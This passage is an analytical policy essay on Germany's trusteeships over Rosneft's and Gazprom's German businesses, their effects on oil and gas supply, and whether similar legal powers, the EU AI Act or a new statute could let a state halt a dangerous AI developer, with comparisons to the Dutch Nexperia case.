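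Not all of this can be attributed to the trusteeship, because Germany might have lost the gas without it. The company's new shareholder had ordered its liquidation, which would also have put the cheap contracts at risk and might have left no one in charge of the company to buy replacement gas.

### Western companies in Russia

Russia has since put a number of Western companies' Russian businesses under "temporary management", its counterpart to a trusteeship. The reported official reasons do not mention the German trusteeships in any of these cases:

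| Date | Businesses affected | Reason Russia gave |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2023 | Unipro and Fortum's Russian business | Decree aimed at companies from "unfriendly countries" |
| 17 September 2026 | Auchan, Nestlé, Lemana PRO (formerly Leroy Merlin), FM Logistic | Their home countries' involvement in military action against Russia |
| 28 September 2026 | Metro | None in the order |
| 15 October 2026 | Tarkett, Ontex, Menshen, Kappa Rus, Eviosys | The role of EU states in the war |

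The April 2023 decrees, which Global Trade Alert lists, have the most plausible connection to Germany. They covered Unipro, the Russian subsidiary of Uniper, which the German state had owned since December 2022, and Russia issued them six weeks after the court in Leipzig upheld the Rosneft trusteeship. But they also covered the Russian business of Fortum, a Finnish company, and Finland had not taken over Rosneft's refineries. Both businesses were among the largest Western-owned power producers in Russia, so they would have been obvious targets for retaliation against sanctions in general.

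The connection is weaker for the measures of autumn 2026. Meduza's *Putin places German retailer Metro's Russian assets under temporary control* (2026) reports that the Kremlin explained the September decree on Auchan, Nestlé and others by saying that their home countries were "now heavily involved in military action against our country". Of the ten businesses affected in September and October, only Metro and Menshen have German parent companies.

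When the Kremlin transferred control of Metro's Russian business, Germany and Russia were also in a separate dispute. Associated Press' *Kremlin transfers control of German retailer Metro's Russia business* (2026) reported that Germany had blamed Russia for an attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport and closed a Russian consulate in Bonn, and that Russia had closed the German consulate in St Petersburg. Russia denied any part in the attack.

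Metro may have asked for temporary management itself. Meduza's *Le Monde* (2026), a summary of an article in the French newspaper of that name, cites a source who said the company hoped to keep more influence by acting before the Kremlin did. The temporary manager is a company owned by the head of Metro's Russian business, who had registered it three weeks earlier. Metro might therefore have suffered less than the other companies, though the same source called the request risky.

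The October decree gave five manufacturers' Russian businesses to a Moscow company founded in February 2026. Its owner is a former regional official who fought in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Hands Control of 5 Western Firms to Ukraine War Veteran* (2026). The five had combined revenue of more than 53 billion roubles (about $633 million) in 2025, of which the German packaging maker Menshen accounted for 1.4 billion. trend's *Putin stellt EU-Firmen unter Staatsverwaltung* (2026) reported that the Kremlin called the decision "reversible".

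A senior Russian official was more open with Reuters in September, saying the measures were meant to make European countries think about the sanctions they were introducing. Asked which companies might be next, the official said, "Let them be scared." The official was describing a threat about future decisions rather than punishment for a decision made in 2022. Germany's trusteeships may have helped Russia present its own measures as normal, but Russia would probably have come up with them anyway.

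Nobody can know whether Russia would have responded to the Rosneft trusteeship by cutting off all gas, as the chancellor had feared, because Russia had little gas left to cut off when Germany issued the order.

### Crude oil for Schwedt

The trustee ended purchases of Russian crude at the start of 2023. The Schwedt refinery then relied on oil arriving by sea, mainly through Rostock, and on Kazakh crude, which still came through Russia in the Druzhba pipeline. In 2025 the refinery processed 2.15 million tonnes of Kazakh crude, about 20% of its total, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *German government intervenes to save PCK Schwedt refinery*.

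It is hard to say how much output the refinery lost. If 2.15 million tonnes was 20% of the total, Schwedt processed nearly 10.8 million tonnes in 2025, or 93% of its capacity of 11.6 million tonnes. But a German newspaper figure of 130,000 tonnes of Kazakh crude a month, also described as about 20%, implies only 7.8 million tonnes a year, or 67% of capacity. The higher estimate may be misleading, because 2.15 million tonnes is also about 20% of the refinery's capacity. Comparing output directly with the period before the trusteeship is harder still, because the 2021 figure from the legal dispute covers only diesel.

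Either estimate is well above the level at which a refinery has to shut down for lack of crude. The trustee had evidently greatly reduced the dependence on Russia but had not ended it, because Russia could still stop the Kazakh oil. The suppliers had planned to increase these deliveries to 3 million tonnes in 2026, so the dependence would have grown.

On 22 April 2026, Russia's deputy prime minister Alexander Novak confirmed that the transit would stop on 1 May, citing unexplained "technical" reasons. The Ost-Ausschuss der Deutschen Wirtschaft's *OA-Update Sanktionen* (2026) lists other explanations. Kazakhstan's energy minister linked the halt to recent attacks on Russian infrastructure, while Rosneft Deutschland said the Russian energy ministry had prohibited the transit. Some experts thought the Kremlin wanted to remind Germany of its dependence during the energy crisis caused by the war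 in Iran. Russia did not link the halt to the trusteeship, but announced it eight weeks after Germany removed the end date.

Germany let Rosneft keep its shares partly in the hope that Russia would then let Kazakh oil through, and the halt casts doubt on that reasoning. Rosneft's stake may have helped keep the oil flowing for a few years, but a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia had never made significant profits from the transit. Rosneft also could not take its profits out of Germany, so it had little to lose when the oil stopped.

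The Schwedt refinery found replacement crude. Poland had refused extra deliveries through Gdańsk in 2022 because Rosneft was still an owner. In April 2026 the Polish pipeline operator PERN said it could deliver oil to Germany but had received no request. By July the Polish fuel trader Unimot was sending a cargo of South American crude to Schwedt through Poland, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). In August Lausitzer Rundschau's *PCK Schwedt* described Unimot as a new supplier.

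Poland thus let oil through even though Rosneft still held its shares. Poland may have changed its position or objected only to supplying Rosneft's companies, since Shell and Eni also own parts of the refinery and can order their own crude. Either way, Rosneft's ownership was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed in 2022.

*PCK in Schwedt*, an article in the regional newspaper Märkische Oderzeitung, reported at the end of October that the refinery was still running at a good level although the Druzhba pipeline was closed. This is the best evidence that the arrangement works, because Schwedt had lost a fifth of its crude on little more than a week's notice. Lausitzer Rundschau's *PCK-Erdölraffinerie* reported in November that Kazakhstan wants to resume its deliveries but needs Moscow's consent.

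### The pipeline from Rostock

If work on the promised €400 million upgrade had begun in early 2023, it could have been finished by early 2026, just before Russia stopped the Kazakh oil. But Görke and colleagues noted in June 2026 that after three years the European Commission had still not approved the money.

Rosneft's ownership may have contributed to the delay. The members of parliament asked the government whether approval was realistic while Rosneft formally owned its share of the refinery. Rosneft's German companies hold 54.17%, so if the upgrade raised the refinery's value by its full cost, about €217 million of the benefit would go to them. At SEFE the government avoided a similar problem by cancelling the old shares first, which a trusteeship alone does not allow.

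In July 2026 the ministry was reassessing the project, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Bund stellt Ausbau der Öl-Pipeline für PCK auf Prüfstand* (2026). A day later it confirmed that no negotiations with the Commission were under way (wallstreetONLINE's *Verhandlungen für Ölpipeline-Ausbau gestoppt* (2026)). MOZ's *PCK-Raffinerie in Schwedt* reported that Reinhard Simon, an elected representative from Schwedt, accused the federal government of breaking its word.

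The ministry may have concluded that it no longer needed the pipeline as much. dpa-AFX's *Bund sieht Versorgungssicherheit für PCK-Raffinerie gestärkt* (2026) reports that a week earlier the ministry had said the new replacement deliveries strengthened Schwedt's security of supply. That conclusion is defensible if the Polish route stays open. But the ministry had justified taking Rosneft's voting rights partly by the need for this upgrade, and four years later the state had still not decided whether to build it.

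### Whether the region would have run short

The strongest doubt about the Rosneft trusteeship comes from the Berlin Senate, the city's government, which had no part in ordering it. On 5 March 2026 the Senate answered questions from a member of the city's parliament, Hansel (2026), in *Versorgungsrisiken durch PCK-Raffinerie Schwedt*. It did not expect a shortage in Berlin or Brandenburg even if the Schwedt refinery had to cut production, because the region had large reserves and many refineries and ports in Germany and its eastern neighbours could supply fuel instead. The Senate added that supply had continued without interruption even when Russian oil deliveries ended in 2022.

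The Senate's answer is in tension with the ministry's claim that Schwedt's output would be hard to replace, and Rosneft could quote the answer in court. The Senate gave it six days after the ministry ordered the unlimited trusteeship, which also requires a risk to essential demand.

However, the Senate's answer is weaker evidence than it appears. The Senate said it had no insight into the refinery's operations and was not involved in the talks about the refinery's future. It also had good reason to reassure people, since drivers who expect a shortage may cause one by filling their tanks. Its remark about uninterrupted supply covers a period when the trustee was already running Rosneft's companies.

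A better test would be a similar refinery that lost its bank, its insurer and its usual crude but had no trustee. No such case exists, so the argument depends on how likely each step towards a shortage was. Without the trusteeship, Rosneft's companies would probably have lost their remaining banks by the end of 2022, because one had already given notice. It is less certain that Schwedt would then have stopped, since Shell and Eni also needed it and might have helped keep it open. It is least certain that a stop would have left Berlin without fuel, rather than with more expensive fuel.

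The case for the Gazprom Germania takeover is stronger. The owner had already ordered the liquidation, and it takes few assumptions to conclude that liquidating a gas company of that size would have caused trouble. It is unclear whether the state needed the voting rights, or whether large loans and a ban on the liquidation would have been enough.

### Kept running or frozen

On a favourable reading of the two cases, trusteeship kept essential companies running, and the losses were tolerable. SEFE survived and may soon be sold for nearly as much as the state put into its equity. The Schwedt refinery still has more than 1,000 employees and, by its own account, provides the fuel for about nine out of ten cars in Berlin and Brandenburg. The retaliation that most clearly followed from a takeover cut Germany's Russian gas supply by about 3%, shortly before Germany lost the rest anyway.

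Critics can reply that trusteeship froze the companies. The pipeline is still a plan, nobody has said who will pay the €15 billion to convert the refinery, and Rosneft has not sold. A synthetic aviation fuel plant planned for the refinery's site has a public grant of about €350 million, but in June it still needed the consent of all the refinery's owners.

The main reason for this standstill seems to be that Rosneft still owns the shares, which makes public money hard to justify and private investors cautious. The legal limits on what a trustee may sell explain only part of it, because a trustee can still vote to approve an investment, including the aviation fuel plant. The six-month time limit cannot be the main cause either, because the government removed it in February 2026 and put the pipeline on hold five months later. Görke and colleagues also asked about the consent of Shell and Eni,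 so the trustee may not be the only one holding up the plant.

SEFE's case supports this explanation, because it went from trusteeship to state ownership within eight months and the government could then give it capital and prepare a sale. The favourable reading therefore fits SEFE and the first year or so at Rosneft's companies, when the main task was to keep the refinery running. The criticism becomes more convincing the longer the Rosneft trusteeship lasts, since a refinery that puts off large investments can run well for years and still not be viable in the long term. A government that feared an AI developer's next model might regard the same standstill as a success.

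The refinery's employees have also faced short deadlines. On 11 May 2026 the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, visited Schwedt and extended the government's job protection there by six months, to the end of December.

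## Whether a power to keep a firm running can make an AI developer stop

The German cases suggest a way for a state to halt work on a dangerous AI model:

1. A state can take the votes in a company away from its owners within a day.
2. Whoever holds the votes can direct the company's managers.
3. The managers can end a training run or shut a model down.
4. So a state can make an AI developer stop by placing it under trusteeship.

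The first three statements are roughly true of a German company, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it also requires that the law let a trustee use the votes for this purpose. Section 17 of the Energy Security Act doesn't allow that, and the Foreign Trade Act allows it only in unusual cases.

### Testing the premises

The ministry acted on Gazprom Germania in three days, but it had to wait for parliament to create the power it used on Rosneft Deutschland. A government can act within a day only if an existing statute already covers the case.

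The second premise holds for a GmbH, whose shareholders can give the managers binding instructions. In a stock corporation, shareholders elect a supervisory board, which appoints the management board and can dismiss its members only for good cause, so even someone with all the votes might need weeks to stop a training run. Section 17 avoids this delay. According to the statute text at TH Wildau, the ministry's order may let the trustee dismiss and instruct managers, whatever the company's legal form. A trustee could have more power over a stock corporation than its owner had. A lawsuit would not delay the trustee either, because the order stays in force while the court considers the case.

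Managers can tell their staff to end a training run, so a trustee could at least stop what the German company does itself. Whether that removes the danger also depends on staff, computers and copies of the model abroad.

### Why section 17 points the other way

Section 17 covers only companies that operate critical infrastructure in the energy sector, so it does not apply to an AI developer. Extending it to AI would not be enough to stop one, because the power requires a danger that the company will fail in its tasks, and a developer that finishes its next model on schedule is fulfilling them. The trustee also has to work towards continuing the business.

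The Bundesverwaltungsgericht explained in its Rosneft judgment that lawmakers based the section on the assumption that energy companies normally provide enough energy out of their own economic interest, so the state needs to step in only when this mechanism fails. A government that wants to stop an AI developer has the opposite problem, because the developer's economic interest leads it to train and sell the model.

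A ministry that used section 17 as a pretext would also risk losing in court. Judges look at the reasons officials actually had when they issued the order. Later events count only if they show that an improper purpose was already decisive then. In Rosneft's case, the trustee's three-month wait before ending purchases of Russian crude helped the ministry. But a trustee who closed an AI developer on the first day would give the owner strong evidence of a pretext.

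The instruction to stop buying Russian crude is nevertheless the best argument for using trusteeship as a template, because it shows that a trustee can use the owner's voting rights to stop an activity. A federal agency ended a line of business that the owner wanted to keep, and the companies complied within weeks.

However, the instruction stopped only an input, and the refinery kept producing fuel from other crude. Under a similar law for AI services, a trustee could probably withdraw a dangerous new model and serve customers with an older one, or cancel a training run that the existing service did not need. The duty to continue the business would be an obstacle if the company had only one model, or if all its models were dangerous. Even the precedent for stopping an input is uncertain, because the court never decided whether the instruction itself was lawful.

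### Three test cases

The table applies the three German powers to three imaginary companies.

| | Section 17, Energy Security Act | Section 6, Foreign Trade Act | Section 6a, Foreign Trade Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin AI developer with a foreign parent | No | Possibly, for dealings with the parent | Only if certain Russian state-controlled groups direct it |
| Data centre that counts as critical infrastructure | No, unless the company or its group also runs critical energy installations | Possibly, for services to foreign customers | Same condition |
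| Energy company that supplies an AI developer | Yes, but only to protect the energy supply | Hardly | Same condition |

The ministry could probably use section 6 to forbid the Berlin developer from sending model weights to its parent abroad, at least for six months. Such a ban would restrict an action in foreign trade, so it would fit the section better than the trusteeship over Gazprom Germania did.

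Training a model in Berlin is harder to treat as foreign trade. The ministry could argue that the money and instructions come from a foreign parent, but this argument is weak if the model would be just as dangerous under a German owner. The ministry would have a better case if a buyer from outside the EU had just acquired the developer without reporting the purchase, because the Foreign Trade Ordinance requires such buyers to report large stakes in certain AI developers, including makers of systems that could carry out cyberattacks automatically. The ministry could then repeat its argument about Palmary, but it would again have to show that the owner had broken a reporting rule.

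Section 6a looks more promising at first. As published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen*, 2026), it contains no duty to continue the business and is not limited to energy. It covers companies on the same list that includes AI developers. The ministry must show a concrete danger to public security or another protected interest, which is stricter than the "potential risk" in the Federal Network Agency's English summary. It must also check every six months whether the conditions still hold, and lift the order if they do not.

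But section 6a depends on the EU's ban on business with certain Russian-controlled companies, so it normally wouldn't cover a developer with an American or Chinese parent. If it does cover a developer, a trusteeship could help that developer keep operating. The EU ban already prohibits others from renting computers to the company or buying its services, and appointing a trustee makes such business legal again. A government that wanted the developer to stop might do better not to appoint a trustee.

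A large data centre can count as critical infrastructure under German rules, because information technology is one of the sectors they cover. Its operator then has duties to guard against failure, but the government cannot put the operator under trusteeship using section 17, which covers only energy.

The one exception is a data centre owner that also runs a power station above the threshold. If that owner is in danger of failing to supply electricity, the ministry could take over the voting rights in the whole company. In a power shortage, the trustee could then probably switch off servers to feed more electricity into the grid. This would stop the AI model lawfully, but because of the shortage rather than the model.

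Section 6 may be more useful here. Renting computers to a developer abroad is a cross-border service, so the ministry could forbid a particular contract if it endangered public security. A big training run needs a lot of computing power for weeks or months, and losing it midway would be a serious setback. The developer could still look for a data centre in another country, and section 6 would not help against a purely German customer.

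Section 17 can apply to a large energy supplier, but only if the supplier itself is likely to fail. The trustee would then have to keep serving customers, including the AI developer. Cutting off the developer because of what it does with the electricity would have little to do with securing supply.

The older part of the Energy Security Act comes closer to a power to stop an AI developer. In an energy crisis, the government can ration electricity by decree, and it could give AI training low priority. Anyone who disobeys faces fines of up to €100,000, and up to two years in prison for persistent violations. The authorities can also impose penalty payments above €100,000 if the company would otherwise profit from disobeying. But these powers end with the crisis, so the government could not use them to keep a training run switched off once there was enough electricity again.

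### A plain prohibition

A government that only wants a company to stop an activity can forbid it and leave the owners in charge. The EU's AI Act already contains such a power for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots and many other applications. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*, text as of 27 July 2026).

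The developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can request information and access to a model for testing, require safety measures, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million, which it might accept if it expected the model to earn several billion.

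The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers, prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues". Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that it may use its formal powers if these do not settle its concerns. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Under the AI Act, the Commission may require measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the condition for withdrawal, a more severe step, is less clear, since the request need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still demand strong reasons for withdrawing a model.

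The AI Act reaches further than a German trusteeship in one respect, because it applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission can therefore order an American developer to withdraw a model from that market, whereas a German trustee could vote only the shares of a German company.

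The prohibition covers release better than training. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission end a training run. It also gives the Commission no clear way to stop a developer from using a finished model internally without releasing it.

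Parliament completed Germany's law for enforcing the AI Act on 10 July 2026. The law appeared in the law gazette on 28 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026) and took effect the next day. It made the Federal Network Agency, which also votes Rosneft's shares, the main supervisor. The agency now supervises AI used in areas such as critical infrastructure, education and the management of workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

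The Federal Network Agency can restrict a dangerous AI system or take it off the German market, but it gets no voting rights in the company, so it isn't a trustee for AI companies. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) applies to AI systems, meaning applications such as a program that ranks job candidates. The Commission supervises the general-purpose models behind them, and recent amendments to the AI Act expanded the AI Office's enforcement powers, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

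The agency's orders can also take longer to take effect. Under the German law, lawsuits do not suspend orders about AI in financial services, medical devices or radio equipment. For most other systems the ordinary rule applies, and a lawsuit suspends an order unless the agency specifically requires immediate compliance and justifies this. A trusteeship under section 17 always takes effect immediately.

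The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's reasons for preferring a trusteeship to individual orders are strong when the state wants a refinery to find new oil supplies, upgrade a pipeline and keep its insurer. They are much weaker when the state wants one AI model taken off the market, because that takes a single order and anyone with an internet connection can check whether the developer has obeyed.

A ban is harder to enforce against a secret training run, because an official outside the company can't easily tell whether the computers are training the forbidden model or doing something harmless, and managers might divide the run into smaller jobs. A trustee could help by seeing the business from inside, as at Rosneft's companies. It would therefore make sense to ban the training first, and to give a trustee the shareholders' voting rights only if there were evidence that the managers would evade the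 ban.

### Section 17(1) rewritten for AI

A law for this second step could keep the structure of section 17(1), but it would have to apply to a company that might go on doing something harmful, whereas the existing section applies to one that might stop doing something useful.

| Term in section 17(1) | Version for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company, itself or through affiliated companies | The same | A developer may keep its staff, computers and models in separate companies. |
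| Operates critical infrastructure in the energy sector | Trains or operates an AI model above a threshold | The threshold keeps small developers out. |
| Concrete danger | The same | The state still has to point to facts. |
| Without a trusteeship | A prohibition would not avert the danger in time | Taking the votes becomes the second step. |
| The company will not perform its tasks | Training or operating the model will cause harm | The danger now comes from activity. |
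| A threat to security of supply | Death or serious injury on a large scale, or the loss of vital public services | Ordinary product faults and political disputes are not enough. |

The whole clause might read:

> The ministry may place a company under trusteeship if the company, directly or through affiliates, trains or operates an AI model above the threshold, if there is a concrete danger that this will kill or seriously injure many people or disable vital public services, and if a prohibition would not avert the danger in time.

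A second clause would have to replace the duty to continue the business with a duty to stop the dangerous activity as far as necessary, secure the model, and keep the rest of the company running. Without the last requirement, the trustee might close a harmless translation service because the same company was training a dangerous model.

The threshold is hard to set. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. This number is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing. A threshold based on what a model can do would fit the danger better, but officials would have to test the model to know whether the law applied.

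The words "without a trusteeship" also need more careful drafting than in the original law. Rosneft wanted the judges to compare the harm from an oil cut-off with the good and bad effects of the trusteeship. The judges held that the phrase did not require this comparison and referred only to whether the measure was proportionate. That was tolerable when the trustee was there to prevent an interruption, but an AI trustee would cause one, and people may by then depend on the model for medical advice or to run a power grid. The law should require the ministry to estimate the harm from switching the model off as well as from leaving it on.

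EU law may prevent Germany from creating a power to stop an AI developer. According to its first recital, the AI Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the Act itself permits it. Germany could argue that an emergency law is a matter of national security, for which member states remain responsible. That argument is plausible for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but much less so for one that might put many people out of work. The EU could avoid the problem by creating the power itself.

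### When a disputed risk becomes a concrete danger

The court's sliding scale, on which graver harm needs less probability, seems to favour a state that fears a catastrophe. The difficulty is that experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by far more than anyone disagreed about Russian oil. Suppose a test suggests that a new model can help people carry out an attack that would kill 100,000 people:

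| | Worried official | Sceptical expert |
|---|---|---|
| The test reflects a real ability | 50% | 5% |
| Someone uses it in an attack within six months | 10% | 1% |
| The attack succeeds | 20% | 2% |
| All three | 1% | 0.001% |

The official's figures imply an average of 1,000 deaths and the expert's imply one, though neither set looks unreasonable at any single step. A court could check the facts behind each figure, but it could hardly work out the right answer itself.

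A scale based only on probability times harm would have a worse problem. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth means 8,000 expected deaths, more than in the official's scenario. The state could then take over almost any company by imagining a bad enough outcome. The court's rule that a bare possibility is not enough prevents this, but it doesn't specify a minimum probability.

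A July 2002 judgment by the same court, which the Rosneft judges cited for their sliding scale, gives some guidance. The court held that a mere suspicion of danger did not justify a state decree on dangerous dogs. If experts can't yet say whether a suspected cause leads to harm, parliament has to decide whether the authorities may act as a precaution.

On this approach, general arguments that advanced AI might escape human control would probably not establish a concrete danger, and neither would a survey in which many researchers considered a catastrophe possible. The ministry would need facts about a particular model, such as repeated tests in which the model completed the critical steps of an attack, together with signs that the developer was about to release it. Experts would not all have to agree. In Rosneft's case, the judges thought the managers saw less risk because of their professional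 position, and they let the ministry be more cautious. Judges might reason the same way about engineers whose careers depend on a model's release.

Parliament could instead write a precautionary law, which would let the ministry act on a well-founded suspicion. The AI Act's standard of a "serious and substantiated concern" is closer to this. Such a suspicion would be a reasonable basis for a short pause while experts repeat a test, because the developer would lose little if the suspicion proved wrong. Taking away an owner's voting rights for six months on a suspicion is harder to justify. The law could therefore allow a pause on a well-founded suspicion but require a concrete danger for a trusteeship.

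### For and against such a law

Supporters of a takeover law can argue that a government should not have to improvise in an emergency. The ministry managed to improvise in April 2022 partly because a transfer of shares had not been reported. An AI developer with good lawyers might not fail to report such a transfer, and a danger from a model could develop faster than parliament can pass a bill.

A trusteeship can also be milder than a ban backed by ruinous fines. Such a ban might destroy a developer, whereas a trustee could halt one project, keep the staff employed and return voting rights to the owners once the danger had passed. But a developer whose value lies mostly in its next model would lose a great deal even during a short halt, so its owners would have a stronger claim to compensation than most.

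Such a law could also make developers less honest. A company that could lose control because of an alarming test might run fewer tests or keep quiet about the results. Rosneft's managers had already become cautious with the ministry by the summer of 2022. Parliament could partly offset this by making tests compulsory and by letting a developer keep its voting rights if it reported a danger and stopped voluntarily. The law would not stop developers from training their models in another country, or competitors abroad from continuing.

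The most serious objection is that whoever can stop a model can also use it. A trustee with all the votes could instruct managers to give the security services access to the model, or to change how a chatbot answers questions about the government. A government might even welcome a real danger as a chance to take control of a powerful technology. The Rosneft judgment offers limited protection against this, because the court accepted a real danger as sufficient even though the order also suited the government's other plans. The owners also never got a full account of the trustee's instructions, and the same secrecy at an AI developer could hide abuse.

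A partial solution is to give the trustee less power than section 17 does. A law for AI could take only the consent requirement from the 2022 orders, apply it to large training runs, releases and transfers of model weights, and leave other decisions to the owners. The state could then veto these actions but could not tell the company what to build. This would work only if the managers obeyed, so the law might still need to allow for replacing those who did not.

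The person with the veto also need not work for the government. The February 2026 law that introduced section 6a also created the *Anteilspfleger*, or share custodian, for companies that cannot function because the EU ban prevents an owner from voting. A court appoints the custodian at the company's request. The custodian takes no instructions, reports to the court every six months and may not sell the shares. An AI law could use the same arrangement but have the ministry, rather than the company, request the appointment. The court would need to decide within hours, and the custodian would need engineers who could tell whether a training run had stopped.

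## What a trustee would control inside an AI company

A trustee can command only what the company controls. This hardly limited the trustee of Rosneft's German companies, because the parent could try to take out cash but could not move the Schwedt refinery out of Brandenburg. However, much of what makes an AI model dangerous can be sent out of a country electronically, and some of it may never have been in the country to begin with.

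### The parts of an AI developer

Suppose an American developer owns a GmbH in Berlin with a few hundred researchers, and a German law lets the ministry put the GmbH under trusteeship.

The model weights are the easiest part to lose. Kimi K2, a Chinese model whose developer published its weights in 2025, has about one trillion of them. At one byte each, they fill one terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 13 minutes. The trustee could have the Berlin managers delete their copy or lock it away. But the parent probably has its own copy, and if it administers the group's computer accounts, it could lock the Berlin office out soon after hearing of the order.

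Even a developer's headquarters may be unable to control copies of its models that customers already run. Anthropic supplies its Claude models to the Pentagon (the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense). In a lawsuit between the two, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it runs on the Pentagon's systems. A trustee with every vote in Anthropic would therefore have been unable to shut down those copies.

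Developers rent much of their computing power. The trustee could end a training run wherever the computers are, but only if the Berlin company, rather than its parent, signed the rental contract. Computers are the part of an AI company that most resembles a refinery, because nobody can move tens of thousands of chips, with their power supply and cooling, overnight. The country that hosts the data centre may therefore be better able to stop a training run than the country where the researchers work.

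A trustee can tell researchers to stop a project but cannot keep them from resigning. Staff opposition can undermine legal control, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within five days of the dismissal the company had agreed to take him back. A walkout would matter less to a trustee who only wanted to stop a model, since a laboratory cannot train one without researchers, but the researchers could continue their work at a competitor.

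Customer access is the simplest thing to cut off if the Berlin company runs the service. If the parent serves German customers from American servers, only a measure that binds the parent will stop the service, such as withdrawal from the market under the EU's AI Act.

The parent itself is out of reach. Votes in a company give power over that company and its subsidiaries, but not over its owner.

| Part | What the trustee could order | What could leave | What may be abroad from the start |
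|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Delete or lock the Berlin copy | A full copy, within minutes | The parent's and customers' copies |
| Rented computers | End contracts that the Berlin company signed | The work, if the parent finds other computers | Most of the data centres |
| Staff | Stop a project | Anyone willing to resign | Research teams in other offices |
| Customer access | Switch off a service run from Berlin | Customers, to the parent's own service | Servers and sales contracts |
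| Parent company | Nothing | Projects it gives to another subsidiary | The whole company |

A trustee who holds the votes in a local company therefore controls the dangerous activity only if that company heads the group, or if it alone has the weights and the computers. For most of the leading developers, only an American or Chinese trustee would have that control. Britain would do a little better than Germany because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American group owns both the company and the computers it uses.

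A trusteeship over the Berlin company could still be useful. The trustee could see internal test results, keep the local team from contributing to a dangerous model, and preserve evidence for authorities elsewhere. The trusteeship would also slow the parent company down if the Berlin researchers were hard to replace.

### Six months in AI development

The German ministry issued its Rosneft trusteeship order 173 days after its first memo on the idea. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days later. At that pace, a developer could release two more versions in 173 days and have most of a third finished. By the time the ministry signed an order, its file might describe a model the developer had already replaced.

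A government can act much faster when it already has a statute it can use, as the ministry did at Gazprom Germania. In June 2026 the US government used existing export-control law to restrict Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, three days after their release.

The length of an order matters more for a model than for a refinery. A refinery is much the same after six months, but a halted model may by then be behind what competitors sell. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same software flaws that had led the US government to act. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if it is right, halting one developer would have denied attackers very little.

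### Nexperia, a company split in two

The closest recent parallel to the German cases is the Dutch case of Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese electronics company Wingtech. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. In 2025 it made wafers, the discs that contain the unfinished chips, in Hamburg and Manchester, but finished about 70% of its chips in China, mainly in Dongguan.

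On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law. The order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year while normal production continued. The government feared that the company's owner would move technology and production capacity to China. American pressure also contributed. Court documents later showed that US officials had told the ministry in June that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to be exempt from American export restrictions.

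The minister's order resembled the consent requirement in the German orders and did not change who held the voting rights in Nexperia. On 1 October, at the request of other Nexperia executives, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. A week later, the court took control of the company from Wingtech by placing all but one of Nexperia's shares with a custodian and appointing an independent director with a deciding vote.

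China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October, before the Dutch government had announced its order, by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting finished chips. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Chinese unit told its employees that they could disregard instructions from the Netherlands. In late October, Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the unit was not paying for them.

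In early November, China began to allow exports for civilian use. On 19 November Karremans suspended the order after seven weeks and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into how Nexperia had been run under Zhang.

Both sides have since gone to court in their own countries. In August 2026 a court in Dongguan froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (more than €270 million) belonging to Nexperia and the Dutch equipment maker ITEC, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) described the freeze as new leverage for Wingtech, whose finances had been badly hurt by losing control of Nexperia.

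By early November, Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. It alleges that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*).

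The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) sets out the ruling, partly from Wingtech's own stock-exchange filings:

- Wingtech has to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan. One demands an end to the Dutch investigation, and the other demands all shares in Nexperia free of charge if the investigation goes on.
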